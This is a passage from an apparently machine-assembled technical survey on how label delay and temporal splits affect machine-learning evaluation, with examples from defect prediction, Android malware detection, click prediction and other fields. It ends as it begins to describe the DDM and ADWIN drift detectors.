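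| Project | Days until a quarter of defects surfaced | Days until half surfaced | Days until three quarters surfaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | 2 | 15 | 140 |
| Camel | 2 | 29 | 266 |
| Nova | 20 | 97 | 268 |
| Tomcat | 11 | 201 | 871 |
| Spring-Integration | 75 | 417 | 1,030 |

These figures cover only defects that had surfaced when the researchers collected the data, so the true delays are longer.

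### A fall in the defect rate that never happened

Suppose that 20% of a project's changes are defective in every year. Developers find half of the defects within a year of the commit, and half of the remaining ones in each further year. An analyst who collects the labels today would see this:

| Age of the changes | Apparent defect rate | Share of "clean" changes that are defective |
|---|---|---|
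| 5 years | 19.4% | 0.8% |
| 3 years | 17.5% | 3.0% |
| 2 years | 15.0% | 5.9% |
| 1 year | 10.0% | 11.1% |
| 3 months | 3.2% | 17.4% |

A plot of the defect rate by commit date would show a steep recent improvement, even though the developers write code exactly as before. If the analyst plotted the rate again next year, the rate for changes that are now one year old would have risen from 10% to 15%, and the apparent improvement would have moved to newer changes.

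The comparison is fairer if the labels from every period have the same time to mature. If the analyst counts only defects found within three months of each commit, the rate is 3.2% in every year. This works as long as developers find bugs equally fast throughout, which may not be true. Song and Minku (2023), in *A Procedure to Continuously Evaluate Predictive Performance of Just-In-Time Software Defect Prediction*, found signs that defects take longer to surface later in a project's life, perhaps because the code becomes more complex. In that case, the three-month rate would fall even if the code had not improved.

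Immature labels can also look like concept drift. If every defect has a 50% chance of surfacing within a year, the apparent risk of a one-year-old change is half its true risk. A true risk of 60% appears as 30%, and a true risk of 10% appears as 5%. The odds fall to 0.29 times their true value for the riskier changes and 0.47 times for the safer ones. Label shift would multiply both odds by the same factor, so an analyst who checked for a common factor would wrongly conclude that the relation between changes and defects had changed.

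### Training, testing and monitoring

Late labels affect training first. McIntosh and Kamei recommended retraining on the last three months of data, but Cabral and colleagues point out that this study implicitly assumed labels were available right after the commit. In the example project, only 8% of the defective changes from the last three months would have the correct label. The apparent defect rate in the training data would be 1.6%, and the model would learn to predict that almost no changes are defective.

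Late labels also make test scores wrong, even for a well-trained model. The model that flags 80% of defective changes and 10% of clean ones has a precision of 0.67 at a defect rate of 20%. When the test changes are one year old, only half of their defects have surfaced, so half of the model's correct alarms count as false and the measured precision is 0.33. In general, measured precision is true precision multiplied by the share of flagged defects that have surfaced. Measured recall stays at 80% if the model catches early-surfacing and late-surfacing defects equally well.

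Finally, a team cannot see a fall in performance until the labels arrive. If the model starts to miss more defects today, half of the additional misses will still be unknown in a year. Any drift detector that needs labels has the same delay. The team may also see a decline that isn't real, because measured precision will be lower on recent changes than on older ones even if the model works equally well on both.

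### Time travel through the labels

An evaluation that trains on older commits and tests on newer ones can still use information from the future. Suppose a researcher downloads the example project's history at the start of 2026, trains a model on the changes from 2021 and tests it on those from 2022. The downloaded labels include defects that developers found as late as 2025, and they show a defect rate of 19.1% for 2021. A team training a model at the start of 2022 would have seen a rate of 5.6% for the same changes, so the researcher's score describes a model that nobody could have built at the time.

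To avoid this, the evaluator has to reconstruct the training labels as they stood at the moment of prediction. The test labels should use everything known at the time of the evaluation. The same change may therefore need different labels for training and testing. For example, a change from late 2021 whose bug surfaced in 2024 should be labelled clean when used to train a model for 2022, but defective when used as a test case.

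Even careful studies can train on some labels that would not have been available at prediction time. Tan and colleagues labelled their training data with what was known at the end of each test period. This suits a team that scores a whole period's changes in one batch. But if a model scores each change at commit time, its training labels include discoveries made up to 60 days after the commit on Jackrabbit and up to a year after it at Cisco.

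A fixed delay for all labels may not be enough either. Half of the Camel defects in the table took at least 29 days to surface, roughly three times the 50-commit delay that Hesamolhokama and colleagues allow. Final labels released after that delay would therefore often not yet have been known at that point.

### Leaving a gap before the test period

One remedy is to leave a gap between the training and test periods. The evaluator trains only on changes from before the gap, so their defects have more time to surface before the model has to make predictions. (The gap that deals with dependence between neighbouring examples has a different purpose and may need a different length.) In the example project, a model that trains on one year of changes would see these rates:

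| Gap | Average age of the training data | Apparent defect rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 years | 5.6% |
| 1 year | 1.5 years | 12.8% |
| 2 years | 2.5 years | 16.4% |
| 3 years | 3.5 years | 18.2% |

Tan and colleagues suggest making the gap and the test period together about as long as a bug typically takes to be fixed. On Jackrabbit, a gap of 0.2 years raised precision by 14.4 percentage points on average. On PostgreSQL, a gap of one year raised it by 15.5 points, although their main experiments on that project used 0.2 years.

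Leaving a gap between the training and test data makes the training data older, which matters more in fast-changing projects such as OpenStack than in the slower-moving ones that Jahanshahi and colleagues studied. A score obtained with a gap applies only to a team that leaves the same gap in practice. If the team trains on everything up to yesterday, its model will learn from less mature labels than the evaluated model did.

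### How long to wait before calling a change clean

An evaluator can set a waiting time instead of a gap. A change counts as clean once that time passes without a defect, and as defective as soon as a defect surfaces, even if it was counted as clean earlier. A short wait produces more wrong labels, while a long one leaves the evaluator with older examples.

Two studies tested waits of 15, 30, 60 and 90 days on the same 13 GitHub projects and reached different conclusions. Song and Minku studied continuous monitoring, in which a team uses each label as soon as it arrives to estimate how well the model works now. *On the Validity of Retrospective Predictive Performance Evaluation Procedures* (Song, Minku and Yao, 2023) studied the usual research procedure, in which researchers collect all labels at one date and estimate how well a method would have worked over the whole history.

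To get nearly true labels for comparison, both studies kept only changes old enough for 99% of the known defects to have surfaced, then used the first 5,000 changes of each project. They measured performance by G-mean, the square root of the product of recall and the share of clean changes that the model correctly predicts to be clean. The error is the difference between the G-mean calculated with the labels available at the time and the G-mean calculated with the nearly true labels.

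| | Continuous monitoring | Retrospective evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Defective changes labelled clean with a 15-day wait | About 50% | About 30% |
| Effect of the waiting time on the error | Significant; longer waits were usually worse | Not significant |
| Size of the differences or errors | 90 days worse than 15 by a median of 3.7 points, and by up to about 25 | Errors always below 3 points, with a median below 1 |

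In monitoring, a change gets its clean label exactly when the waiting time ends, but in a retrospective evaluation the waiting time is only a minimum, and most changes are far older. In the example project, 97% of defective changes would still look clean 15 days after the commit. If the project had eight years of history, only 18% would look clean in a retrospective evaluation with a 15-day wait. A 90-day wait would reduce the monitoring figure from 97% to 84%, but the retrospective figure only from 18% to 16%.

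The age of the test data also matters more in monitoring than in retrospective evaluation. With a 90-day wait, every estimate of current performance relies largely on changes that are at least 90 days old. A retrospective evaluation loses only the clean changes from the last 90 days, about 3% of an eight-year history.

Longer waits made monitoring worse even though they produced fewer wrong labels. Song and Minku repeated the analysis with the nearly true labels, so that only the age of the data could affect the result. Longer waits still gave significantly worse estimates, which suggests that stale test data did more harm than wrong labels. They recommend a default wait of 15 days. Longer waits were better in four projects, including Nova, where 90 days worked best, but the time developers took to find defects did not reliably predict the best wait.

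The choice between models was less sensitive. Song and Minku compared four versions of a model, each trained with a different waiting time. When the evaluation used a 15-day wait, the estimated ranking matched the true one in seven projects. In each of the other six projects, one of the six pairs of models was in the wrong order.

For retrospective studies, Song and colleagues conclude that 15 days is enough and that projects with only 1,000 changes are usable. This is reassuring for G-mean, but precision is much more sensitive to wrong labels. If 30% of the defective changes in the earlier precision example were labelled clean, the model's measured G-mean would fall only from 0.85 to 0.83, while its measured precision would fall from 0.67 to 0.47.

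The monitoring results may also be too favourable. Song and Minku averaged true and estimated performance over the whole history before comparing them, so overestimates at some moments could cancel out underestimates at others. A team watching for a sudden fall in performance needs an accurate estimate at that moment, when the error could be much larger than the published figures.

Neither study shows that label delay can safely be ignored during training. Song and Minku warn that ignoring it remains a serious problem because it leads to overoptimistic scores.

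### Learning from late labels when the class balance changes

In their ten projects, Cabral and colleagues also tracked the share of defective changes among the labels as they arrived, using a 90-day wait. In Camel, the share fell from about 40% to below 10%. They suggest that the software may have become less faulty as it matured, or that developers may have found defects faster at the start. Only the first explanation would mean that the true base rate fell. In Spring-Integration, the share dropped to almost zero for a time early in the project. This project also had the longest median delay, so many of its early defects may not have surfaced by then.

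Defect models often compensate for the rarity of defects by giving defective examples more weight in training. This can go wrong if the class balance changes. Cabral and colleagues compared several ways of setting the weights, all with models that kept learning as labels arrived:

| How the method sets the balance | Average G-mean | Average difference between recall on defective and on clean changes |
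|---|---|---|
| Fixed after the first 500 examples | 45.0% | 55.3 points |
| Fixed, with defective examples held back until the wait ends | 45.9% | 53.5 points |
| From a window of recent examples only | 54.8% | 45.7 points |
| From a continuously updated estimate | 60.7% | 33.2 points |
| Updated estimate plus a correction (ORB) | 63.0% | 23.0 points |

The worst case was Fabric8, where the method that held back defective examples recognised 99.95% of clean changes but only 0.13% of defective ones. Few of the first 500 examples were defective, and the method kept the resulting weights for the rest of the project.

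ORB, the researchers' own method, also monitors the model's recent predictions. If the model flags too many changes, ORB gives new clean examples more weight, and if it flags too few, ORB gives new defective examples more weight. ORB can therefore decide on a correction without waiting for labels, although the examples it reweights still arrive late. Compared with the updated estimate alone, ORB mainly made the two recalls more equal and improved G-mean only slightly. The researchers chose the methods' settings using the first 5,000 changes of each project, more than half of the smallest project's history. The reported averages are somewhat optimistic if they include those changes.

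### Card fraud

Credit card fraud detection has the same problem, but its labels arrive differently. Investigators quickly check some of the transactions that the detector flags. Transactions they don't check count as genuine unless the cardholder disputes them, which may take weeks. Cabral and colleagues describe a fraud detection method that trains one classifier on labels that arrive early and another on labels that arrive late, which requires knowing in advance which labels will be late. The method would not work for code changes, because any change may get its true label within a day, at the end of the waiting time or years later.

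The early fraud labels are also a biased sample, because the detector helped select them. They show how many of the checked alarms were real, but not how much fraud the detector missed. To measure recall, an evaluator has to wait for the disputes.

Code review can create a similar bias if reviewers look harder at flagged changes. Suppose that, after a year, 75% of the defects in flagged changes have surfaced but only 25% of those in other changes. A model that flags 160 of 200 defective changes would then have 120 known successes and 10 known misses, so its measured recall would be 92%, compared with a true recall of 80%. *A Practical Human Labeling Method for Online Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction* (Song, Minku and colleagues, 2023) encourages researchers to use more realistic human labelling methods, so that their performance estimates come closer to what a team would see in practice.

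## How large is the effect in malware detection, advertising, medicine and other fields?

The effect ranges from none, in one test of click prediction, to the difference between a near-perfect model and a useless one, in a study of ship fuel use. The evidence is most thorough for malware detection, because researchers can use public collections of millions of dated Android apps.

### Five years of Android apps

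For *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) collected 259,230 Android apps dated from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malware. They labelled the apps using VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines. They counted an app as harmless, or "goodware", if no engine flagged it and as malware if at least four did, and they left out apps flagged by one to three engines.

They tested Drebin, a linear classifier that uses the permissions, system calls and similar features found in an app's files, without running the app. They scored it with ten-fold cross-validation on all five years, and then in time order, training on 2014 and testing on 2015 to 2018. Separately, they varied the share of malware by discarding apps. The last column below adds the F1 of a rule that flags every app:

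| Malware in training and test data | F1, ten-fold cross-validation | F1, time order | F1 of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| 90% | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

Drebin's score drops by 0.38 in the first row and only 0.18 in the second, but its time-ordered result is worse in the second row relative to a baseline of flagging every app as malware. That baseline would score higher than Drebin's 0.80 in the second row, because 90% of the apps there are malware. In the first row, where 10% are malware, Drebin's 0.47 is well above the baseline.

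The malware share of the test data doesn't always have a large effect on F1. When Drebin was trained on 10% malware, its F1 in a time-ordered evaluation was 0.47 on a test set with 10% malware and 0.53 on one with 90%. This version raised few false alarms, so having less goodware in the test set could improve its precision only slightly. When Drebin was trained on 90% malware, it flagged far more apps, and the same change in the test set raised its F1 from 0.39 to 0.80.

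When Drebin was tested in time order, most of its errors were missed malware. With 10% malware in both the training and test data, it missed 13,251 of roughly 20,000 malicious apps over the four years and raised 3,201 false alarms. It caught about a third of the malware.

### Three constraints on experiments

Kan and colleagues propose three constraints for a realistic test. The first is that every training app must be older than every test app. Malware comes in families of closely related variants, and random folds almost always split a family between the training and test data. In use, a detector must also classify malware from families that did not exist when it was trained.

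The second constraint is that the goodware and malware in each test period must come from the same dates. Researchers often take the two from different sources, and if the malware is older, a classifier can separate the classes by the version of Android's functions that each app calls. The mismatch can raise or lower the score. When Kan and colleagues broke this constraint on purpose, Drebin's F1 at 10% malware was 0.30, lower than in the realistic test.

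The third is that the share of malware in the test data must match the share in the wild; only the share in the training data may be tuned. The true share is uncertain, so even a careful test leaves a wide range for precision. Kan and colleagues cite estimates from 6% to 16% and settled on 10%. In the time-ordered test, Drebin flagged about 34% of malware and 1.8% of goodware. At those rates, its precision would be about 0.55 if 6% of apps were malicious and 0.79 if 16% were.

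None of the three constraints concerns the date of the labels. Antivirus engines may recognise a malicious app only long after its release, so labels downloaded years later can introduce the same time travel into training as late bug reports do. The time-ordered score may therefore still be somewhat too high.

### Ageing classifiers or harder years?

One F1 score for four years does not show when a classifier failed. Kan and colleagues therefore calculate F1 for every month and summarise the months by the area under time (AUT):

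AUT = [1 / (N − 1)] × Σ [P(k) + P(k+1)] / 2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1

Here P(k) is the score in month k, and N is the number of months. Suppose that F1 is 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 in four successive months. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.75, 0.55 and 0.50, and their mean, the AUT, is 0.60. AUT is thus an average of the monthly scores in which the first and last months have half the weight of the others, regardless of how many apps each month contains. A classifier with a steady F1 of 0.60 would get the same AUT, so the monthly scores are still worth plotting.

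Over the first 24 months, DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features as Drebin, had an AUT of 0.64, compared with 0.61 for Drebin. Over all 48 months, DeepDrebin had 0.49 and Drebin had 0.50. An earlier version of the study, which covered a shorter period, had suggested that the neural network aged better.

A falling AUT could mean that the classifier became outdated or that later apps were harder to classify. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, provide the comparison needed to tell these apart. They trained Drebin on each year and tested it on the next, using a collection of the same size, source and period, apparently the same one. The table shows AUT for each test year:

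| Test year | Drebin trained on 2014 | Drebin trained on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.80 |

Both studies ran essentially the same test in the first row and got nearly the same result, which suggests that the other rows are comparable too. The classifier from 2014 scored 0.39 on apps from 2018, while the one from 2017 scored 0.80. The older classifier therefore did badly because it was out of date, not because the 2018 apps were especially hard to classify.

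Much of the fall from 0.85 to 0.47 comes from leaving the classifier unchanged for up to four years. When Kan and colleagues retrained Drebin every month on all the apps up to that point, its AUT over the four years was 0.79, not far below the cross-validation score. Cross-validation also used more training data, about 233,000 apps at a time compared with fewer than 60,000 in the 2014 training set.

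Kan and colleagues regard full monthly retraining as an upper limit, because it needs 201,490 new labels, or about 138 a day. They cite an estimate that an average company can hand-label 80 apps a day. Labelling only the 1% of apps for which Drebin's predictions were least certain raised its AUT from 0.50 to 0.63.

The one-year-ahead scores also vary, from 0.63 to 0.80. Chow and colleagues call this temporal luck, and it can change which method appears best. MalScan, a detector based on the graph of function calls in an app, beat Drebin in the 2018 test, 0.83 to 0.80. In the other three years it trailed by between 0.10 and 0.33, so a researcher who had tested only on 2018 would have picked the weaker method for those years. Chow and colleagues recommend repeating the test over several training years and reporting the mean and standard deviation of the AUT.

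### Which date does an app have?

All these results depend on the apps' dates. An Android app can have several, and Chow and colleagues sort them into three kinds.

A creation date records when someone last modified the app's code file. Attackers can easily alter it, and Android development tools released after 2016 remove it by default. Even a correct creation date can mislead, because criminals republish old malware. Industry partners told the researchers that some malware still circulates years after it first appeared.

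To demonstrate the problem, the researchers twice sampled apps with creation dates from 2014 to 2018, once from everything available in 2025 and once from only what had been available in 2019. In the 2025 sample, more of the malware from 2017 and 2018 belonged to families already present in 2014. The distribution for the same past period therefore depended on when the data was collected, much as defect rates change when late bug reports arrive.

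A third-party date records when an app reached a service such as VirusTotal or AndroZoo, the research archive that supplied the apps in these studies. Chow and colleagues compared these dates with the Google Play publication dates of about 430,000 apps published between 2021 and 2023. On a scale where 1 means identical timing, agreement was between 0.13 and 0.23 for VirusTotal and between 0.24 and 0.76 for AndroZoo. Even after allowing for delays, the VirusTotal dates for malware in 2023 matched the publication dates no better than random later dates did.

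Chow and colleagues therefore recommend the third kind, the date a market published the app. This is the right choice for a detector that protects a market, because the detector would have to make its decision on that date.

Wrong dates can bias a score either way. If an app is dated too early, it may end up in the training data even though no detector could have seen it by then, and the score will be too high. If republished malware keeps its original date, it will be missing from the later test periods, where it would have been easy to recognise, and the score will be too low. Without reliable dates, an evaluator cannot tell which effect is larger.

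The sources of the apps can also distort an evaluation. Chow and colleagues compared two data sets that satisfied the three constraints and covered the same years, yet five detectors all scored higher on one of them, APIGraph. Its malware came mostly from a malware archive and its goodware from Google Play. To test the effect of such a difference, the researchers trained Drebin on goodware and malware from different markets. F1 was 0.90 when the test data had the same arrangement but 0.08 when they swapped the markets, because the classifier had mostly learned to recognise where an app came from.

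APIGraph also counted an app as malware only if at least 15 antivirus engines flagged it. When the researchers rebuilt the data set with a threshold of two, the AUT of HCC, the strongest detector on APIGraph, fell from 0.84 to 0.77, and over the last 18 months it fell to 0.68. A strict threshold can make drift look milder than it is because it leaves out the malware that engines disagree about, which is probably the hardest to detect. In the other data set, changing the threshold made no significant difference.

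### A million apps over twelve years

The longest record is that of Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*. It contains 1,008,381 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, without 2015, and about 37% of them are malware. The researchers trained four kinds of classifier on 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year as a test of performance without much drift. These are the results for LightGBM, a form of gradient boosting:

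| Test period | F1 | Recall | False positive rate | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last months of 2013 and 2014 | 0.975 | 98.3% | 2.7% | 0.996 |
| 2016–2017 | 0.595 | 49.5% | 1.9% | 0.741 |
| 2018–2025 | 0.472 | 35.9% | 1.3% | 0.780 |

The F1 scores are hard to compare across years because the share of malware in the data varies. Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps, which is far from the share in the wild, but could not find enough malware for some years. Recall and the false positive rate do not depend on that share. Recall fell so far that the classifier missed most malware, and the false positive rate fell too.

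ROC AUC was slightly higher in the last period than in the middle one, but recall was lower. Part of the later loss may therefore come from a threshold that no longer suited the scores. F1 also varied widely around its averages, with a standard deviation of about 0.28 across years and repeated runs.

Haque and colleagues departed from time order by choosing features using training data from every year up to 2025, whereas Kan and colleagues used data from 2014 alone. This does not necessarily inflate the scores, because a classifier trained on 2013 and 2014 cannot learn much from a feature that appeared only later, and the selection may have dropped features that were useful in 2014 but rare afterwards.

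Haque and colleagues ran the same classifiers on APIGraph, training them on data from 2012. LightGBM's ROC AUC fell only from 0.989 in 2013 to 0.957 in 2015–2018. Chow and colleagues found that APIGraph's malware is easier to recognise and that much of it comes from a different source than the goodware, which may explain why this decline was so much smaller.

### Data that adversaries produce

Malware authors have a motive to change the features that a detector relies on, whereas in most fields the data change for reasons unrelated to the model. Haque and colleagues give the example of SoumniBot, a trojan that scrambles its manifest, the file in which an Android app declares its permissions and components. Detectors such as Drebin take many of their features from that file.

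Drift therefore harms the detection of malware much more than the recognition of goodware. In LAMDA, recall collapsed while the false positive rate stayed low, and Kan and colleagues likewise saw little decline in how well Drebin recognised goodware. The malware itself changes, whereas under label shift only its prevalence would change, so correcting for the base rate cannot restore the lost recall.

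Adversaries also make it less safe to assume that drift will stay slow, because malware writers can test a new app against existing detectors and alter it until it passes. A year with little drift is therefore poor evidence that the next year will be similar. The decay of a research prototype may even understate that of a commercial product, since few criminals have a reason to evade a classifier that nobody uses.

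Deliberate evasion explains only part of the loss. Android's functions and developers' habits also changed during these years, and the experiments do not separate these causes. Results for other kinds of malware suggest that the size of the loss depends on the platform. Kan and colleagues trained a classifier on three months of Windows programs and found an AUT of 0.80 over the next 21 months. For PDF files the AUT was 0.97, but over only ten weeks. Kan and colleagues suggest that Windows changes more slowly than Android and that the PDF format is stable. Part of the decline on Windows occurred because the data set's creators had deliberately added malware that was harder to detect in 2018.

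### Clicks and flights

Advertisers use models to predict the probability that a person will click on an advertisement, and base their bids on it. Liu (2026), in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, compared random and time-ordered splits of ten days of advertising logs with 40.4 million records. Liu trained three models on five days and tested them on the next day, then moved both periods forward by one day.

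With the first window, random splits raised ROC AUC by between 0.0135 and 0.0163, depending on the model and the random seed. With the second window, the differences in the main run were between −0.0009 and 0.0008. The random split had 20% more training data than the first time-ordered split but only 1% more than the second, so part of the first gap may be due to training-set size. Two and three days further on, however, the random split's advantage in ROC AUC was between 0.009 and 0.019, so the second window does not show that time is irrelevant.

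Calibration suffered more, at least for logistic regression. Liu measured the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual click rates, which was 0.0051 with the random split and 0.0092 in the test on the next day. The ratio was similar with other seeds and with the second window. For the two neural networks, the ratio varied too much between seeds to support a conclusion.

Calibration did not worsen steadily with distance from the training data, although Liu had expected it to. For logistic regression with the first window, the error over four successive days was 0.0091, 0.0116, 0.0082 and 0.0057. The models predicted too few clicks on some days and too many on others.

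This also made the errors hard to correct. Liu adjusted each model's probabilities using data from the six hours before each test period, but this made calibration worse in about a third of cases, partly because evening traffic can differ from the next day's. Adjustments based on twelve hours of data made calibration worse much less often. In a simulated auction, these adjustments changed profit by less than 0.3% either way, so a statistically clear calibration error may have little financial effect.

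The gap is larger for flight delays, over a similarly short time. *Aeolus* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used 287,845 flights from the first fifteen days of June 2024 to predict late arrivals with seven neural networks. The average ROC AUC was 0.639 under random splits and 0.582 under time-ordered splits. Guessing gives 0.5, so the random splits overstated the models' average advantage over guessing by about 70%. All seven models scored lower under time-ordered splits, by 0.023 to 0.094, and TabulaRNN fell from second place to sixth.

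Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to leakage and to changes in the distribution, but they measured neither. Leakage seems the more likely main cause, because the data cover only fifteen days. Flights on the same day share weather and congestion, and one late aircraft delays its next flights. A random split therefore lets a model learn about a bad day from some of its flights and then predict the others. The test period also covered only the last fifth of the data, about three days, and the weather on those days may have been unusual.

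### Records seconds apart

Two studies of sensor data make the role of neighbouring records clearer. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, trained a random forest to recognise five kinds of attack on an electricity network, as well as normal operation. They divided the recordings into 1,529 half-second windows and tested the same model in four ways:

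| Test | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Shuffled folds | 0.96 |
| Contiguous folds | 0.93 |
| Training on the past, testing on the next block, averaged over eight dividing points | 0.88 |
| Training on the first 75%, testing on the last 25% | 0.80 |

Contiguous folds separate most neighbouring windows but still train on later data, so Hoque and colleagues attribute the first loss, 0.03, to leakage between neighbours and the larger losses after it to drift. The defect prediction experiments could not separate these two causes. The separation here is imperfect because the last two tests also train on less data than the contiguous folds do, and results for individual blocks in the third test ranged from 0.77 to 0.97.

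"Drift" here is also very different from five years of evolving malware, because the usable data for each kind of attack last less than three minutes. Each kind also comes from a separate recording, so the model may partly recognise the recording session instead of the attack. Every test in the table uses the same sessions for training and testing, so Hoque and colleagues treat even the time-ordered scores as an upper limit.

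In the same comparison, four other model types all lost between 0.05 and 0.12. A neural network that processed five successive windows at once lost the most. Its score under shuffling was the highest of any model, at 0.99, and it fell to 0.87.

The most extreme result comes from *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues, 2026). The models predicted a numerical target, the fuel use of a Canadian icebreaker, from about 3.9 million records taken once a second over ten months. The paper reports R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average. A random forest scored 0.99 under a random split, but −0.36 when trained on the earlier records and tested on the later ones. Ridge regression, a simple linear model, scored 0.80 under the random split and 0.84 under the chronological one.

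A ship's speed and fuel use hardly change within a second, so under a random split almost every test record has a near-copy in the training data. Unlike ridge regression, a random forest is flexible enough to exploit this. Repeating the random split ten times gave almost identical results, but this agreement doesn't show that the results are valid, because every repetition had the same flaw.

### Portraits, papers and reviews

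Image and text classifiers allow comparisons over much longer periods. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained models on data up to a given date, then compared their scores on held-out examples from the latest training period with their scores on all later periods.

In one task, models classified students as male or female from American school portraits taken between 1905 and 2013. The best convolutional networks were about 93% accurate on portraits from the training period and 79% accurate on later ones. A simple network that ignores the spatial layout of the image started at 69% accuracy and lost only about 7 points. The stronger models had apparently relied on details, such as hairstyles, that distinguished the sexes in one period but not in another.

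Performance was far more stable when models assigned scientific papers to seven subject areas. On titles and abstracts from 2000 to 2025, most model families started with a ROC AUC of about 0.97 to 0.98 and lost 0.03. Holzinger and Colletti suggest that the language model that supplied the text features had been trained on text containing the later vocabulary. A model built in 2000 could not have had this advantage, so its performance might have declined more.

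Among models predicting the star ratings of Amazon reviews, those that used word order were the most accurate in the training period, but their accuracy also fell fastest afterwards. For both the portraits and the reviews, selecting models by their held-out scores from the training period would have favoured those whose accuracy later fell the most.

### Ranking and calibration in medicine

Liu's distinction between ranking and calibration also matters in medicine, because doctors may act directly on a predicted probability. If better hygiene makes a complication rarer, but the patients who develop it look the same as before, the result is label shift. A model's ROC AUC stays the same, but its predicted risks become too high, so doctors who treat everyone above a fixed predicted risk will treat many patients unnecessarily.

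Suppose instead that a new drug mainly protects older patients, whom the model rates as most at risk. The model then ranks the wrong patients highest, so its ROC AUC falls. Lowering all its probabilities by the same factor would not restore the AUC.

The medical imaging experiment by Godau and colleagues illustrates the first problem. However, all its test sets came from the same held-out images, so it cannot measure how much a clinical model's performance drops as patients, equipment and treatments change over the years.

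Measuring that loss in a working hospital is also difficult because doctors' responses to the model's warnings can change the outcomes used as labels. If the model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would otherwise develop the complication, and doctors prevent half of these cases, the records will show only 30 complications among the flagged patients. The model's precision will then appear to be 0.30 instead of 0.60, and an evaluator could mistake the effect of prevention for drift.

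### What explains the spread?

| Field and model | Time span of the data | Metric | Random split | Time order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android malware, Drebin, 10% malware | 5 years | F1 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Android malware, Drebin, 90% malware | 5 years | F1 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Android malware, LightGBM | 2013–2025 | F1 | 0.975* | 0.472 |
| Clicks, logistic regression, first window | 10 days | ROC AUC | 0.746 | 0.732 |
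| Clicks, logistic regression, second window | 10 days | ROC AUC | 0.746 | 0.746 |
| Flight delays, average of seven models | 15 days | ROC AUC | 0.639 | 0.582 |
| Attacks on a power grid, random forest | Minutes | Macro-F1 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Ship fuel use, random forest | 10 months | R² | 0.99 | −0.36 |
| Ship fuel use, ridge regression | 10 months | R² | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| School portraits, convolutional network | 1905–2013 | Accuracy | 93%* | 79% |

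(An asterisk marks a score on held-out data from the training period, which is similar to a random split but not the same.)

Some of the spread comes from the use of different metrics. F1 depends on the threshold and the base rate, so it can fall much further than ROC AUC for the same model. Malware still shows the largest drop when the fields are compared on ROC AUC. LightGBM's ROC AUC fell by more than 0.2 on the LAMDA malware data, compared with 0.06 for flight delays, 0.03 for the topics of scientific papers, 0.02 to 0.04 for the defect predictors that Hesamolhokama and colleagues updated online, and at most 0.02 for clicks.

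The length of the record alone explains little about the size of the effect. A dataset covering 15 days of flights showed a larger loss in ROC AUC than one covering 25 years of scientific papers. The model's age when it makes its predictions, relative to how fast the field changes, matters more. Drebin's AUT fell from 0.72 in its first year of use to 0.39 in its fourth.

The type of model can matter even more when records lie close together in time. Both models used the same ship data, but the random split inflated the score of only the one that could exploit near-copies. This kind of gap would remain even if the ship's operating conditions never changed, whereas the malware gap comes largely from real changes in the apps. Monthly retraining recovered most of Drebin's loss, but more frequent retraining would not make the random forest's 0.99 a realistic forecast for a future voyage.

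## How can drift be detected, with labels and without them?

Retraining a malware detector such as Drebin every month takes many new labels. A team could avoid much of that labelling by retraining only after the data had changed, but it would need to know when that happened. Drift detectors are algorithms that monitor a stream of cases and raise an alarm when it seems to have changed. They can track the model's errors if labels are available, but otherwise only the inputs and the model's predictions.

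### Two detectors that follow the error rate

Gama, Medas and colleagues introduced the Drift Detection Method (DDM) in 2004. After each labelled case, DDM updates the model's running error rate p and its standard deviation:

s = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here n is the number of cases since the start or the last alarm. As long as nothing changes, p should stabilise and s should shrink. DDM stores the values of p and s from when p + s was lowest as p_min and s_min. It gives a warning when p + s exceeds p_min + 2·s_min and an alarm when p + s exceeds p_min + 3·s_min.

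Suppose a model gets 20% of its first 1,000 cases wrong, and p + s is at its lowest then. s_min is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 1,000), or 0.0126, and the alarm level is 0.20 + 3 × 0.0126, or about 0.238. If the error rate then jumps to 40%, the running error rises slowly, because DDM averages the new cases with the first 1,000. The alarm comes after about 147 more cases. With 10,000 earlier cases, the alarm level would be only 0.212, but the alarm would take about 418 cases, because DDM would average the new cases with a longer history.

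Relying on the lowest point also makes DDM prone to false alarms. Suppose the true error rate is always 20%, but the model makes only two errors in its first 30 cases, which has a probability of about 4%. The alarm level is then 0.203. As the running error rises back towards 20%, p + s passes that level at around the 140th case, although the true error rate has not changed.

ADWIN (short for "adaptive windowing"), which Bifet and Gavaldà introduced in 2007, keeps a window of recent results and tries many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the two parts have n₀ and n₁ cases and error rates p₀ and p₁, ADWIN drops the older part when

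|p₀ − p₁| > √( ½ · (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) · ln(4n/δ) )

where n is the length of the whole window and δ controls the risk of a false alarm. With δ at 0.002, a common setting, two halves of 1,000 cases each must differ by 0.123. After the same jump from 20% to 40%, ADWIN would drop the first 1,000 cases once it had seen about 226 new ones. With 10,000 earlier cases it would need about 215, so a long history does not slow it down as it does DDM. Small changes still take long to detect. By this bound, a rise of five percentage points after 10,000 cases goes unnoticed for more than 5,000 further cases. (Implementations use a somewhat tighter bound that takes the variance of the errors into account.)

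### Declines that the overall error rate hides

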